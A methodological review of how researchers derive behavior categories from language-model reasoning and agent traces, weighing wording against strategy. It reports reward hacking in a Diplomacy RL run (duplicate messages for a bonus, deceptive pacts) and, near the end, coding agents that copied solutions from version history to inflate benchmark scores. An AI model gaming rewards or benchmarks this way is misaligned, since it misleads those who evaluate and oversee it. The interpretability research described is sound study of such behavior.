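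Markers can affect the categories before anyone assigns a label. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) developed its codebook by hand from traces of models writing and repairing code. It split the traces at blank lines, then split long segments again at markers such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". This is a sensible way to shorten segments, but it makes many of them start with a marker, which a reader will notice first.

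*TRACES* (2026) trained small classifiers to recognize verification, exploration and self-talk from GPT-4o-mini's labels, and trained others on the same labels, shuffled. Only the classifiers trained on the original labels learned anything. This shows only that the labels are not arbitrary, because an analyst model that labeled every "let me check" as verification would easily pass the same test.

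### Seven operators from sentence openings

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) based their method on wording. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks and took the first three words of every sentence. They kept openings that used only common words and occurred in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks. They then embedded the remaining 5,464 openings and used k-means to sort them into seven clusters, which they call operators.

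| Operator | Typical openings | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Adds a caveat |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Returns to given facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | Considers a possibility |
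| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | States a necessary condition |

A program labels a new trace by looking up each sentence's opening in a list. A matching opening sets the label for all the text up to the next match, and the rest of that text has no effect on the label.

Three judge models assigned 350 held-out segments to operators and were right in 70 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for guessing. However, the judges saw each operator's 12 most typical openings, and the segments still contained their own openings, so a judge could often match one to the other. Those 84 phrases are a small part of the full list, so the judges also had to generalize. The result shows that the openings form groups that other models can recognize. Testing whether the segments also do what the operators' names suggest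 would require hiding the openings from the judges.

The choice of seven clusters also depended partly on a model judge. Lee, Queen and Zou tried 6 to 11 clusters and chose the number that gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a kappa of 0.69. Nine clusters came fairly close, at 0.65.

All seven operators appear in all 12 models, which the researchers take as a sign that extended reasoning has a common structure. But they pooled the openings from all the models before clustering, and any model that writes out its reasoning in English will probably use "let me", "so the" and "we need". The evidence would be stronger if clustering each model's openings separately produced the same seven groups.

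A coherent name is also weak evidence of a coherent group, because a model can give fairly consistent descriptions of segments that have no common behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named each cluster 30 times from different example segments, and the descriptions of a given cluster had a median cosine similarity of 0.66. The median was 0.57 for random mixtures of segments named in the same way, and 0.47 between descriptions of different clusters.

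The weaknesses are easy to see in a labeled trace from Lee, Queen and Zou, in which a model looks for the integer roots of an equation. The sentence "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labeled Hypothesizing, and "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" is labeled Qualifying. Both sentences state conclusions, so both should be labeled Inferring.

Lee, Queen and Zou also ran a test that goes beyond the opening words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read whole traces on graduate-level science questions and judged how much the model that wrote them was reconsidering at each of 1,294 Backtracking segments. The model was rechecking one calculation or fact in 85.4 percent of cases, reopening part of the problem in 12.8 percent, and abandoning its approach in only 1.6 percent. The figures for Hypothesizing were similar, at 80.2, 18.2 and 1.6 percent.

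Gandhi and colleagues use a definition of backtracking that requires a revised approach after an error. Most of the Backtracking segments don't meet this definition, and many would count as verification. The two operators' segments open quite differently, but the judge found no real difference in how far they revised the solution. Counting Backtracking segments to measure changes of strategy would overestimate their number many times over.

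The openings do contain information about success. When Lee, Queen and Zou compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, a small network given only the sequence of operators reached an AUC of 0.70. The share of Backtracking segments alone gave 0.59 and a count of "wait" gave 0.60, so the category predicted success no better than the word. The attempts came from 12 different models, so the network may partly have been detecting which attempts came from stronger models.

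Opening phrases are good at identifying models. A classifier did this with an average AUC of 0.987, but its inputs included the opening phrases as well as the operators, and the phrases alone might be enough to identify a model. *ReasonOps* credits only the operators in its conference abstract, which overstates what the categories contribute.

### Separating actions from language

Another approach is to measure actions and language separately. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, using a method called A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data). They sampled 27,803 traces from 345,667 public agent runs. The sample covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

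They calculated 211 action features for each trace, such as how often the agent plans and how often planning follows evaluation. They also calculated 107 language features, most of which were the share of words in categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion. Before counting words, they removed code, file paths and terminal output. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each task and harness raised or lowered each feature, and subtracted those amounts.

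A feature had to pass three filters to count as a trait of a model:

| Filter | What it requires | Threshold | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models that score high on one task also tend to score high on others | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the variation lies between models | ICC of 0.10 | 79 |

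For the stability filter, Zhao and colleagues correlate the averages from the two halves and correct the correlation *r* for the smaller samples, which gives a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.54 is enough to pass. The last filter uses the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between traces of the same model. The threshold is lenient, since a feature can pass even if 90 percent of its variation is within models.

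Of the 79 surviving features, 31 concern actions and 48 concern language, which means 15 percent of the action features and 45 percent of the language features survived. Action features may have failed more often because their labels are noisier, or because different tasks call for different actions. Either way, an analyst model that looks for any difference between two models will find differences in style more easily than differences in strategy.

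Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why many features rise and fall together. They found two action factors, "planful" and "deliberate", and four linguistic factors, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist". They analyzed action and linguistic features separately, so no factor could combine the two.

The names are easy to misread because they describe wording. A "responsible" model writes "we", "you" and "please", and an "energetic" one narrates its work with phrases like "let me check" and "Great, I can see". An analyst model that isn't given the separation between wording and strategy might well mistake the energetic style for frequent verification.

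The action factors may also depend on wording. To label the actions, GPT-OSS-120B selected up to three short quotations from each step, which could come from reasoning or messages as well as tool calls. A planful model states at almost every step what it will do next, so a model that plans equally well but writes little about it would score low. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, possibly in part because of how much of their reasoning appears in public traces.

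A-B-D induces only the factors. Its action labels come from Act·ONOMY, the taxonomy introduced in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Six researchers built the taxonomy from an existing framework for language agents and 565 descriptions of agent behavior in published papers. It has 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and evaluating), 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Because A-B-D takes this taxonomy as given, a behavior outside the ten actions could not have produced its own factor. Two of the researchers agreed well on the ten actions (kappa 0.87), but they tested this on only 20 sentences, which came from papers and not from traces.

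Planfulness was the only factor with a clear positive correlation with success (*r* = 0.38), which fits the idea that actions matter more than style. Deliberateness had almost no correlation with success (*r* = 0.06). Newer models are also more planful, so the correlation for planfulness may partly reflect newer models being stronger. The responsible style correlates negatively with success (*r* = −0.31), but it correlates even more strongly with model age, and wording such as "please" is unlikely to make an agent fail.

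### Multiple-choice training: a new strategy or a new layout?

Lee and colleagues used the CoT Encyclopedia's six dimensions to study how training data affects reasoning. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples at a time and rewarded only correct answers. To test the effect of format, they trained one model on mathematics problems with free-form answers and another on the same problems with five answer options. To test the effect of subject, they kept the multiple-choice format and switched from mathematics to general knowledge and common sense.

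Changing the format produced effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of up to 1.5, which is very large, while changing the subject produced effects below 0.2. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of the multiple-choice and free-form models in different proportions. On the MATH-500 problems, the share of responses labeled "bottom-up" fell from nearly 85 percent for the multiple-choice model to about 15 percent for the free-form model.

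The strategy probably did change. Answer options let a model compare candidates or rule them out, and even a random guess earns the reward a fifth of the time. Lee and colleagues report that the multiple-choice model considered several approaches early on, whereas the free-form model followed a single line and kept checking it, which is a difference in method however it is phrased. They compare the first approach to breadth-first search, in which a program surveys all the branches, and the second to depth-first search, in which it follows one branch to its end.

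But the writing style changed too. The multiple-choice model wrote short, structured answers, while the free-form model was wordy and repetitive. On a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the free-form model wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model. GPT-4o assigned the labels from this text, so part of the effect may come from wording that can look like a broad or iterative approach.

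The results on MATH-500 make it more plausible that the labels reflect layout, because those problems have no answer options to compare. The multiple-choice model must have carried over something more general, which could be a habit of weighing alternatives or just a way of presenting an answer. The smooth change between the averaged models fits both explanations. To test which is right, the researchers could have had another model rewrite all the responses in one layout, with the mathematical steps unchanged, and then labeled them again. If the effect became much smaller, that would mean the labels had mostly followed the layout.

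Both strategy and layout probably changed, in unknown proportions. The small effect of subject is more reassuring, since it suggests the dimensions do not simply reflect the topics a model trained on. However, Lee and colleagues tested this only with multiple-choice training.

### Categories from internal activations

Some researchers try to reduce the influence of wording by clustering activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence of a trace. They allowed only 5 to 50 features so that each would work like a category, and their final taxonomies had 5 to 15.

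A language model then read 200 sentences for each feature and named their "cognitive function". Because the groups already existed, the wording of its prompt could affect only their names. For one of the models studied, 14 of the 15 category labels matched labels that people had written. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, an average of 93 percent of the features matched between each pair of runs.

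Their strongest evidence comes from using the categories to change another model's behavior. They took a reasoning model and the base model it had been trained from, and ran the two together. Wherever the models disagreed on the next token (a word or part of a word), the autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's activations. The base model then received a push in that category's direction, a vector added to its activations. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid made up:

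$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

For one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 71.5 percent for the base model, 93.4 for the reasoning model and 90.7 for the hybrid, which therefore recovered 88 percent of the gap. Recovery averaged about 76 percent for models trained purely with reinforcement learning, but only about 11 percent for models whose training included a teacher's worked examples. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

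The hybrid's performance depended on which categories it used, which suggests that they are more than labels for style. With randomly chosen categories, recovery fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs tested. With random directions in place of the learned ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

This is better evidence than a plausible category name, though it doesn't entirely separate strategy from wording. Venhoff and colleagues trained the directions to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. A direction might therefore work by producing an opening such as "Let me check", after which the base model does the check by itself. The wording would then be part of how the strategy works.

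Another experiment had nearly the opposite result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, present a method called RISE, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the breaks between reasoning steps. GPT-5 labeled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers looked for features that were most active on each kind. For a direction *w* of length 1, they could remove its part of an activation *h*:

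$$h' = h - w(w^\top h)$$

Weakening or strengthening the reflection direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed the number of reflection steps on competition problems from 90.5 to as low as 58.6 or as high as 166.9. The direction might control only how often the model writes reflective sentences. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model converts a point to polar coordinates with two, four or six reflection steps and reaches the same answer each time.

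They also searched for features that make the model more certain of its next token. Pushing the model in that direction reduced reflection steps by 63 percent and backtracking steps by 83 percent. "Wait" and "Alternatively" became rarer at the start of steps, and numbers became more common. Accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20 percent, a difference of one question out of 30.

Most of the lost reflection may have been filler. The model may also have kept checking its work within its calculations without saying so, which a judge that relies on words like "Wait" would miss. The experiment also had only 30 questions, too few to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues instead adjusted a mixture of three such directions for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.7 points, so this kind of steering can affect more than style.

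### Why low overlap does not settle the matter

If activations and text reveal the same behaviors, the categories derived from each should largely coincide. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of categories for a model that moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They clustered the activations of its reasoning sentences into 12 groups. Separately, a language model labeled sentences by function (reading the grid, solving, checking or concluding).

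They measured the overlap with normalized mutual information. For clusters *C* and labels *L*, it is usually

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;L)}{H(C)+H(L)}, \qquad I(C;L) = \sum_{c,l} p(c,l)\,\log\frac{p(c,l)}{p(c)\,p(l)}$$

*H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a grouping is, and *I* is how much knowing a sentence's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. The result is 0 if knowing the cluster doesn't help predict the label and 1 if each determines the other. It was only 0.131 for 20,366 sentences.

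Part of the shortfall comes from comparing 12 clusters with 4 labels. Even if every cluster fell within one label and the groups on each side were equal in size, the formula would give only about 0.72. The actual score of 0.131 is far lower, so the clusters and labels clearly divide the sentences differently.

The low overlap does not show which grouping is right. Both could be correct, just as recipes sorted by main ingredient and by cooking time might overlap as little. The language model's labels do contain errors. The researchers labeled 152 sentences themselves and agreed with only 32 percent of the model's "checking" labels. The clusters could reflect vocabulary or a sentence's position in the trace.

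Okcu and colleagues judged the clusters without relying on the labels. They interrupted the reasoning at many points, made the model choose a move, and noted when its choice stopped changing. One cluster made up 14.0 percent of the sentences at that point but only 5.9 percent of sentences at similar positions elsewhere in the same traces. Four clusters were 1.3 to 1.65 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed. These clusters therefore have some connection with the model's decisions.

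The labels also shift once the choice settles. Sentences about reading the grid fell from 68 percent before that point to 29 percent afterwards, while sentences about solving rose from 25 to 45 percent. The clusters and labels may capture different parts of the same process. Researchers might prefer the clusters for predicting a change of decision, but they would need these labels, or better ones, to explain it.

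### Changing the words on purpose

The most direct test is to change the wording and keep the meaning, or the reverse. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did both with features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

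A language model then looked for counterexamples to the remaining features. It produced non-reasoning texts that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that suppressed them without changing the meaning. Researchers who infer behaviors from such features, as some have done for a model trained on the board game Diplomacy, may therefore be detecting wording instead. Features found inside a model may still reflect wording because activations are computed from words. Ma and colleagues did not test the small, sentence-level autoencoders of Venhoff and colleagues, which may be less sensitive to single words.

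Okcu and colleagues tested how the model they studied reacts to the form and content of a sentence in its reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and named the model's second choice as the correct move. The model always switched to the named move when its confidence in its final choice had been below 70 percent, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when its confidence had been at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the choice only 9.6 percent of the time, so content accounted for most of the effect in this setting. A category based on form would group the two sentences together despite their different effects on the decision.

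The training experiment by Gandhi and colleagues comes closest to preserving a trace's style while breaking its logic. Llama improved as much when trained on worked examples with wrong answers as when trained on correct ones. But the examples with wrong answers contained both the behaviors and the phrases that usually go with them, so the experiment can't show whether Llama needed the behaviors or the phrases.

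A similar test for an induced taxonomy would be simple. Researchers could write two new versions of each labeled segment, one that keeps the step but drops its usual markers, and one that keeps the markers but drops the step. For step 4 of the Harnby trace, these could be "The divisor has to be the 1990 figure" and "Wait, let me look at that again. Fine." If the category is about strategy, the label should stay after the first change and disappear after the second. ReasonOps would fail the first half by design, because its labels depend only on the opening words. There seems to be no published test of this kind for the other induced taxonomies. People would have to check the rewritten segments, since a paraphrase can easily drop part of a calculation.

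### What a tool call can confirm

Tool calls offer a check that doesn't require rewriting anything. In step 5 of the Harnby trace, the model sends an expression to the code interpreter, and the divisor in that expression shows which base year it used. Suppose that different versions of the trace combine different remarks with different code:

| Text in step 4 | Divisor in step 5 | Label from the text alone | What the call shows |
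|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, I should divide by the 1990 figure." | 12,400 | Self-correction | The model used the corrected base |
| "Wait, I should divide by the 1990 figure." | 15,810 | Self-correction | It did not carry out the correction |
| No remark | 12,400 | None | It changed the base without saying so |
| "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, that's right." | No call | Self-correction or verification | Nothing that confirms a check |

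An analyst who reads only the prose would give the first two versions the same label and miss the third. Paraphrasing the remark would not change any of the divisors. If the traces contained only prose, the analyst could compare the remark with the final answer but would often have no record of the steps between them.

This comparison can also produce categories that neither prose nor calls would reveal alone, such as AutoTraceGT's "signaled-but-unrealized shifts". A tool call allows less freedom in wording than a sentence does, because its arguments must be specific enough for the software to run. This may be why clustering worsened Gill and colleagues' predictions from reasoning text but not those from actions and observations.

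Tool calls also vary in style. One model may write (15810 − 12400) / 12400, and another 15810 / 12400 − 1. An embedding could put these in different clusters even though they give the same result, so an analyst should compare what the expressions calculate, not how they look. An analyst also can't tell from the call whether the remark in step 4 influenced the choice of divisor.

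## A reinforcement-learning run analyzed without fixed categories

Reinforcement learning is a good place to try induction because nobody knows beforehand which habits a reward will strengthen. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried it on a run in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, learned to play the board game Diplomacy with tools. They used two methods to derive hypotheses about how the model's behavior changed, then tested the hypotheses on language models, on people and in new games.

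### The game and the traces

In Diplomacy, seven powers fight for control of Europe in the early 1900s. Before each round of moves, players negotiate and may lie to one another, then they all reveal their orders at the same time. Qwen played France and used tools to send messages, keep a diary, look up the state of the game and submit orders. A typical trace was about 50,000 tokens.

The reward included 0.02 for every message the model sent during a movement phase. A bonus like this encourages negotiation, but it also rewards the model for repeating a message.

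The data came from two training runs with 6,400 traces. In one run the model kept improving, and in the other it stopped. For the analysis, Yan and colleagues took six traces from each of six groups in each of the first 25 batches, which makes 900 traces per run. (A group is a set of attempts that the training procedure scores against one another, as DeepSeek-AI did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.)

### Two routes from traces to hypotheses

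In one method, an analyst model summarizes each trace as a timeline of the game, quoting the messages and diary entries. It then combines the 36 timelines from each batch into one report. Finally, a model reads the batch reports and proposes hypotheses about what increases or decreases during training.

The prompt for that last step contains an example hypothesis called "Increasing Aggression", about a defiant tone, ultimatums and rejected demands. One of the resulting hypotheses, "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", covers the same three things, so it adds little evidence that the behavior occurred. The behavior is probably real, though, because ultimatums also turned up through the other route, whose prompts don't mention them.

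The other route uses a sparse autoencoder, though not on the model that played the game. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, reads the traces, and the autoencoder breaks its activations into about 262,000 features. These features therefore describe Qwen's text as Gemma processes it, and they are no closer to Qwen's internal workings than an embedding would be. Yan and colleagues kept only the tokens that Qwen had written. For each trace $i$ they added up the activations $z$ of feature $f$, then measured how closely the totals followed the batch number $b_i$:

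$$a_{i,f} = \sum_{t \in \text{trace } i} z_{t,f}, \qquad \rho_f = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(a_{i,f}),\, \text{rank}(b_i)\big)$$

A $\rho_f$ near 1 means the feature rises steadily during training, and a value near −1 means it falls steadily. Because $a_{i,f}$ is a sum, a feature can also rise just because the model writes more. About 60 percent of the features were positively correlated with the batch number, and longer traces could explain some of that. For some findings, Yan and colleagues also counted keywords and adjusted the counts for length, which guards against this problem.

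A language model then reads passages in which a feature is highly active and explains what they have in common, a technique called autointerp. It also rates how interesting the feature is on a scale from 1 to 5, and features rated below 3 usually drop out. Single features are often narrow. One responds to references to Napoleon, and another to aristocratic titles. Yan and colleagues therefore added a step called Meta-Autointerp, in which a language model groups the explained features into themes and describes each theme, including typical words and phrases. The Napoleon theme combines four features. All the features in a theme must change in the same direction.

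The Meta-Autointerp prompt calls for descriptions specific enough for a monitor to distinguish samples from different classes, such as early and late training. This is almost exactly the test the hypotheses later had to pass. The prompt for the summary route has no such requirement.

### What surfaced

The two routes found rather different things. The table compares some of the findings with the four predefined behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues.

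| Behavior | Route | Match on the predefined list |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects itself in mid-thought ("Wait") | Grouped features | Verification or backtracking |
| Writes as an emperor, with royal titles | Grouped features | None |
| Switches to French, Italian or another language | Grouped features | None |
| Divides the map into "your area" and "my area" | Grouped features | None |
| Issues ultimatums | Both | None |
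| Concentrates its attacks on Germany | Summaries | None |
| Gets confused when the game's phase and state disagree | Summaries | None |
| Sends duplicate messages | Features | None |

A list of categories drawn from problem solving would have missed nearly everything here, but that comparison shows little because the list was never meant for negotiation. An experienced Diplomacy player would surely have listed ultimatums, spheres of influence and broken promises. The imperial persona, the foreign languages and the duplicate messages are much less likely to have been on anyone's list.

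Most of these less predictable findings are not strategies. Features for "empire" and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, but a message can propose the same alliance without mentioning the crown. The royal persona would be a strategy if it made other players more likely to cooperate, but Yan and colleagues didn't test that. Environment bugs aren't strategies either, but finding them is useful because a developer who learns that the model keeps submitting invalid orders can fix the interface or its instructions.

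The differences between the routes come from their design. A timeline organized by game phase preserves who attacked whom but loses much of the tone. A feature responds to individual tokens, so it picks up tone easily, but it can't represent a promise in spring and a betrayal in autumn as one behavior.

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diaries

The duplicate messages are a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They were unsurprising, since every message earned a bonus. But while reading these traces by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Two features, one for each kind of duplicate, rose and fell together, and a search for repeated text confirmed both patterns.

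The conference abstract of *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a novel pattern in which rewarded behavior generalizes to similar, unrewarded actions. That is plausible, but the model might instead have become more repetitive in general, for reasons unrelated to the bonus, which would also have increased both kinds of duplicate. Repeating the training without the message bonus would help distinguish between these explanations. The duplicates themselves are easy to verify, because anyone can check whether two entries contain the same text. The induced feature was most useful here for identifying traces to read, and a person then made the more interesting discovery.

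### A possible early warning

Yan and colleagues also compared the successful run with the one that stalled. The two runs had similar rewards until about batch 9, but a classifier using 20 features distinguished their traces with an AUC of at least 0.8 from batch 6 onward. Most of the classifier's performance came from one feature, which responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model learned to use that tool only in the successful run.

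A classifier's ability to tell the two runs apart would be weak evidence of a warning sign on its own, because any two training runs diverge, whether or not one is failing. The named feature is more informative because failing to end a phase could plausibly hold a player back. Measuring how often such a signal precedes failure would require several failed runs. A simple count of calls to the tool would probably have worked as well, but only if someone had already thought to count them.

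### Experts and model judges disagree

Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which route had produced them. They marked whether each hypothesis was helpful for understanding the training and whether it was clear. Separately, three language models tried to use the hypotheses to tell early training from late.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Helped model judges |
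|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the summary hypotheses best, but those hypotheses did worst with the judges. The instructions given to the experts may have encouraged this preference a little. Their example of a helpful hypothesis was about strategic deception and resembled a summary hypothesis, while their example of an unhelpful one was about a token at the end of sentences and resembled a poor feature.

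For the judges' test, Yan and colleagues paired a 250-token sample from the first five batches with one from the last five. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each decided which sample came from later (or earlier) in training, once without the hypothesis and once with it. If $c$ answers changed from wrong to right and $b$ changed from right to wrong, out of $n$, then

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{c - b}{n}$$

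A hypothesis passed if its uplift was positive and McNemar's test, which compares $b$ and $c$, gave a *p*-value below 0.05. The highest uplift listed, 53 points, was for self-correction in mid-thought, a behavior that a predefined list would have covered. The hypothesis also included a typical wording, "Wait", that the judges could look for.

### How the samples were chosen

The two samples in a pair did not come from the traces in the same way. For a behavior that increases, the late sample was a passage chosen because it showed the behavior, while the early sample was random. Suppose the behavior appears in a share $q_E$ of early samples and $q_L$ of late ones, and a judge always recognizes it and guesses when both samples or neither contain it. The judge's expected accuracy is then

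$$\text{both random: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q_L - q_E}{2}, \qquad \text{late sample chosen: } 1 - \tfrac{q_E}{2}$$

The second formula doesn't contain $q_L$. A phrase that appears in 10 percent of samples throughout training would give 50 percent accuracy with random pairs, as it should, but 95 percent with chosen pairs. The judges' test therefore mainly measures whether a description helps someone recognize a passage. The evidence that a behavior increased comes from the earlier correlation with the batch number.

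In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compare this method with drawing both samples at random. Features had an average uplift of 8.0 points with chosen samples and 7.0 with random ones, while summary hypotheses averaged 8.3 with both. They conclude that the method makes little difference, but prefer chosen samples because random ones require many more pairs to give a reliable result. These averages also show summary hypotheses doing about as well as features, which seems to conflict with the claim that summaries do worst. Yan and colleagues give no separate average for the grouped features, whose best uplifts were several times larger.

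The number of hypotheses that passed may also depend on how many judgments each one received. Language switching, a grouped feature, had an uplift of 34 points and a *p*-value below 0.0001. A single feature for diplomatic framing words had an uplift of 35 points but a *p*-value of 0.071, so it failed. Such different *p*-values for nearly the same uplift suggest that the grouped feature received many more judgments. If so, the pass rates of 26 of 29 and 9 of 20 are not directly comparable.

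The short samples also favored features. A window of 250 tokens, about half a percent of a typical trace, is enough to show a royal title or a sentence in Italian. But one of the summary hypotheses was that the model proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, and a judge would usually need to see both the message and either the plan or the later orders to recognize this. Yan and colleagues centered the window on a quotation illustrating the hypothesis, but a quotation can show only the pact or only the attack. The poor result for summaries is therefore weak evidence that the summaries were wrong about the model's strategy.

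The pass rate also didn't depend much on the details of the feature route. It was 94 percent when Yan and colleagues added autoencoders for other layers and smaller Gemma models, and about the same when they looked for features linked to reward instead of training time. This consistency could mean that the method is robust, or that the test is easy for any description that quotes typical words.

### When people got the same hints

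In a second user study, 32 volunteers gave 277 responses about 18 hypotheses. They saw pairs of short passages, judged which passage in each pair came later in training, and then judged the same pairs again with a hypothesis as a hint. Accuracy without hints was 48 percent, about chance.

Accuracy was above the baseline with eight hints and below it with ten. Dividing the map into spheres helped most, raising accuracy by 52 points, and the imperial persona raised it by 35. Five of the six summary hypotheses lowered accuracy. The sixth, the growing focus on Germany, raised it by 41 points. It is also the easiest of the six for a reader to spot in a short passage, because the passage names Germany.

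The hint about language switching had raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points, but it lowered people's by 28. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs contained no foreign language, so readers were searching for something that wasn't there. All three hypotheses about behaviors that *decrease* also lowered people's accuracy, including the one about trouble with the tools, where nobody answered correctly. Readers may have noticed the errors but forgotten that errors pointed to the earlier sample, which would be a problem with the hint's wording rather than the finding.

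The individual figures are rough because the 277 responses were split between two conditions and 18 hypotheses, leaving about eight answers behind each accuracy. Someone answering at the baseline rate of 48 percent would get two or fewer of eight right about one time in six, and two right gives a result of −23 points. Yan and colleagues also seem to have subtracted the same 48 percent from every hypothesis's accuracy instead of the baseline accuracy on its own pairs, so a hint shown with difficult pairs would look harmful. Still, the experts' ratings clearly didn't guarantee usefulness, since a hypothesis can be clear, interesting and possibly true without helping anyone interpret a short passage.

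### Playing with the findings in the prompt

Yan and colleagues tested whether the induced behaviors help to win games by instructing an untrained Qwen3 model, playing France, to use them. They added ten behaviors, with three example passages each, to the model's prompt. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, an increase of 14.2 percent.

They report 20 games, ten with each prompt, and a significant difference ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$). If the spreads they give, 8.06 and 2.24, are standard deviations, then for $n$ games per prompt

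$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

This gives 2.06 for ten games, with a *p*-value of about 0.05, and 2.91 for twenty. Either there were twice as many games as stated or the result is borderline. The much larger spread with the new prompt also means the prompt helped far more in some games than in others.

Even if the gain is real, it is hard to attribute to the induced behaviors. The ordinary prompt had no added advice of similar length, and any thirty passages of confident Diplomacy play might help a model that has never trained on the game. Yan and colleagues describe the ten behaviors as grouped features, but two of them, the focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, match summary hypotheses. The examples also don't always fit their headings; for example, one of the three under risk-taking recommends safe moves and avoiding early conflict. A fairer test would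 compare the prompt containing the induced behaviors with an equally long prompt containing advice from a Diplomacy handbook, then remove the induced behaviors one at a time.

### Few other studies of training checkpoints

Yan and colleagues' study seems to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that derives named behavior categories across the checkpoints of a model learning to use tools. Other researchers track such training with categories they chose beforehand. *CodeScout* (2026) counts the commands that code-searching agents use at every tenth training step. Its larger model began with a variety of commands and after about 200 steps relied mostly on two, one to search text and one to print parts of files. *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses a fixed program to scan 420 traces from the start of a run and 420 from the end. The share of traces in which the agent rereads a file it has edited rose from 73.6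 to 98.1 percent. These counts are easy to reproduce, but they can't reveal behavior that the researchers didn't choose to count, such as an imperial persona.

*WebCoder* (2026), a study of agents that build web pages, shows why a feature that rises during training needs to be compared with the agents' tool calls. The agents wrote more often about inspecting the page, but their use of the screenshot tool did not rise correspondingly.

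*OpenThoughts-Agent* comes somewhat closer to induction. For each of two runs, GPT-5 compared 30 pairs of traces from before and after training and tagged the differences. Most of the common tags concerned length and the number of tool calls. In one run, 47 percent of pairs also received the tag "different-solution-strategy", which doesn't specify the new strategy. The two runs differed only in their training tasks, yet self-correction phrases rose by 81 percent in one and fell by 59 percent in the other. Yan and colleagues had no second successful run to compare with their Diplomacy run, so the behaviors that grew in it may also be particular to that run.

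Du, Tang and colleagues (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026) tracked features across 13 checkpoints of a small model that solved math problems without tools. They trained one autoencoder on the model's activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The features that grew were mostly for arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems shrank. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. If Diplomacy training works similarly, many of the features that correlate with the batch number will reflect how the model presents its output, and the imperial persona may be one of them.

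*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method for finding behavior in tool calls that nobody listed in advance. A language model summarizes each tool call without its task-specific details. The method then embeds the summaries and highlights regions where one group of traces is denser than the others, and a person reads examples from those regions. On the coding benchmark Commit0, this revealed agents that copied the original solution from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. The groups compared were different models or different tasks, but they could just as well be early and late checkpoints.

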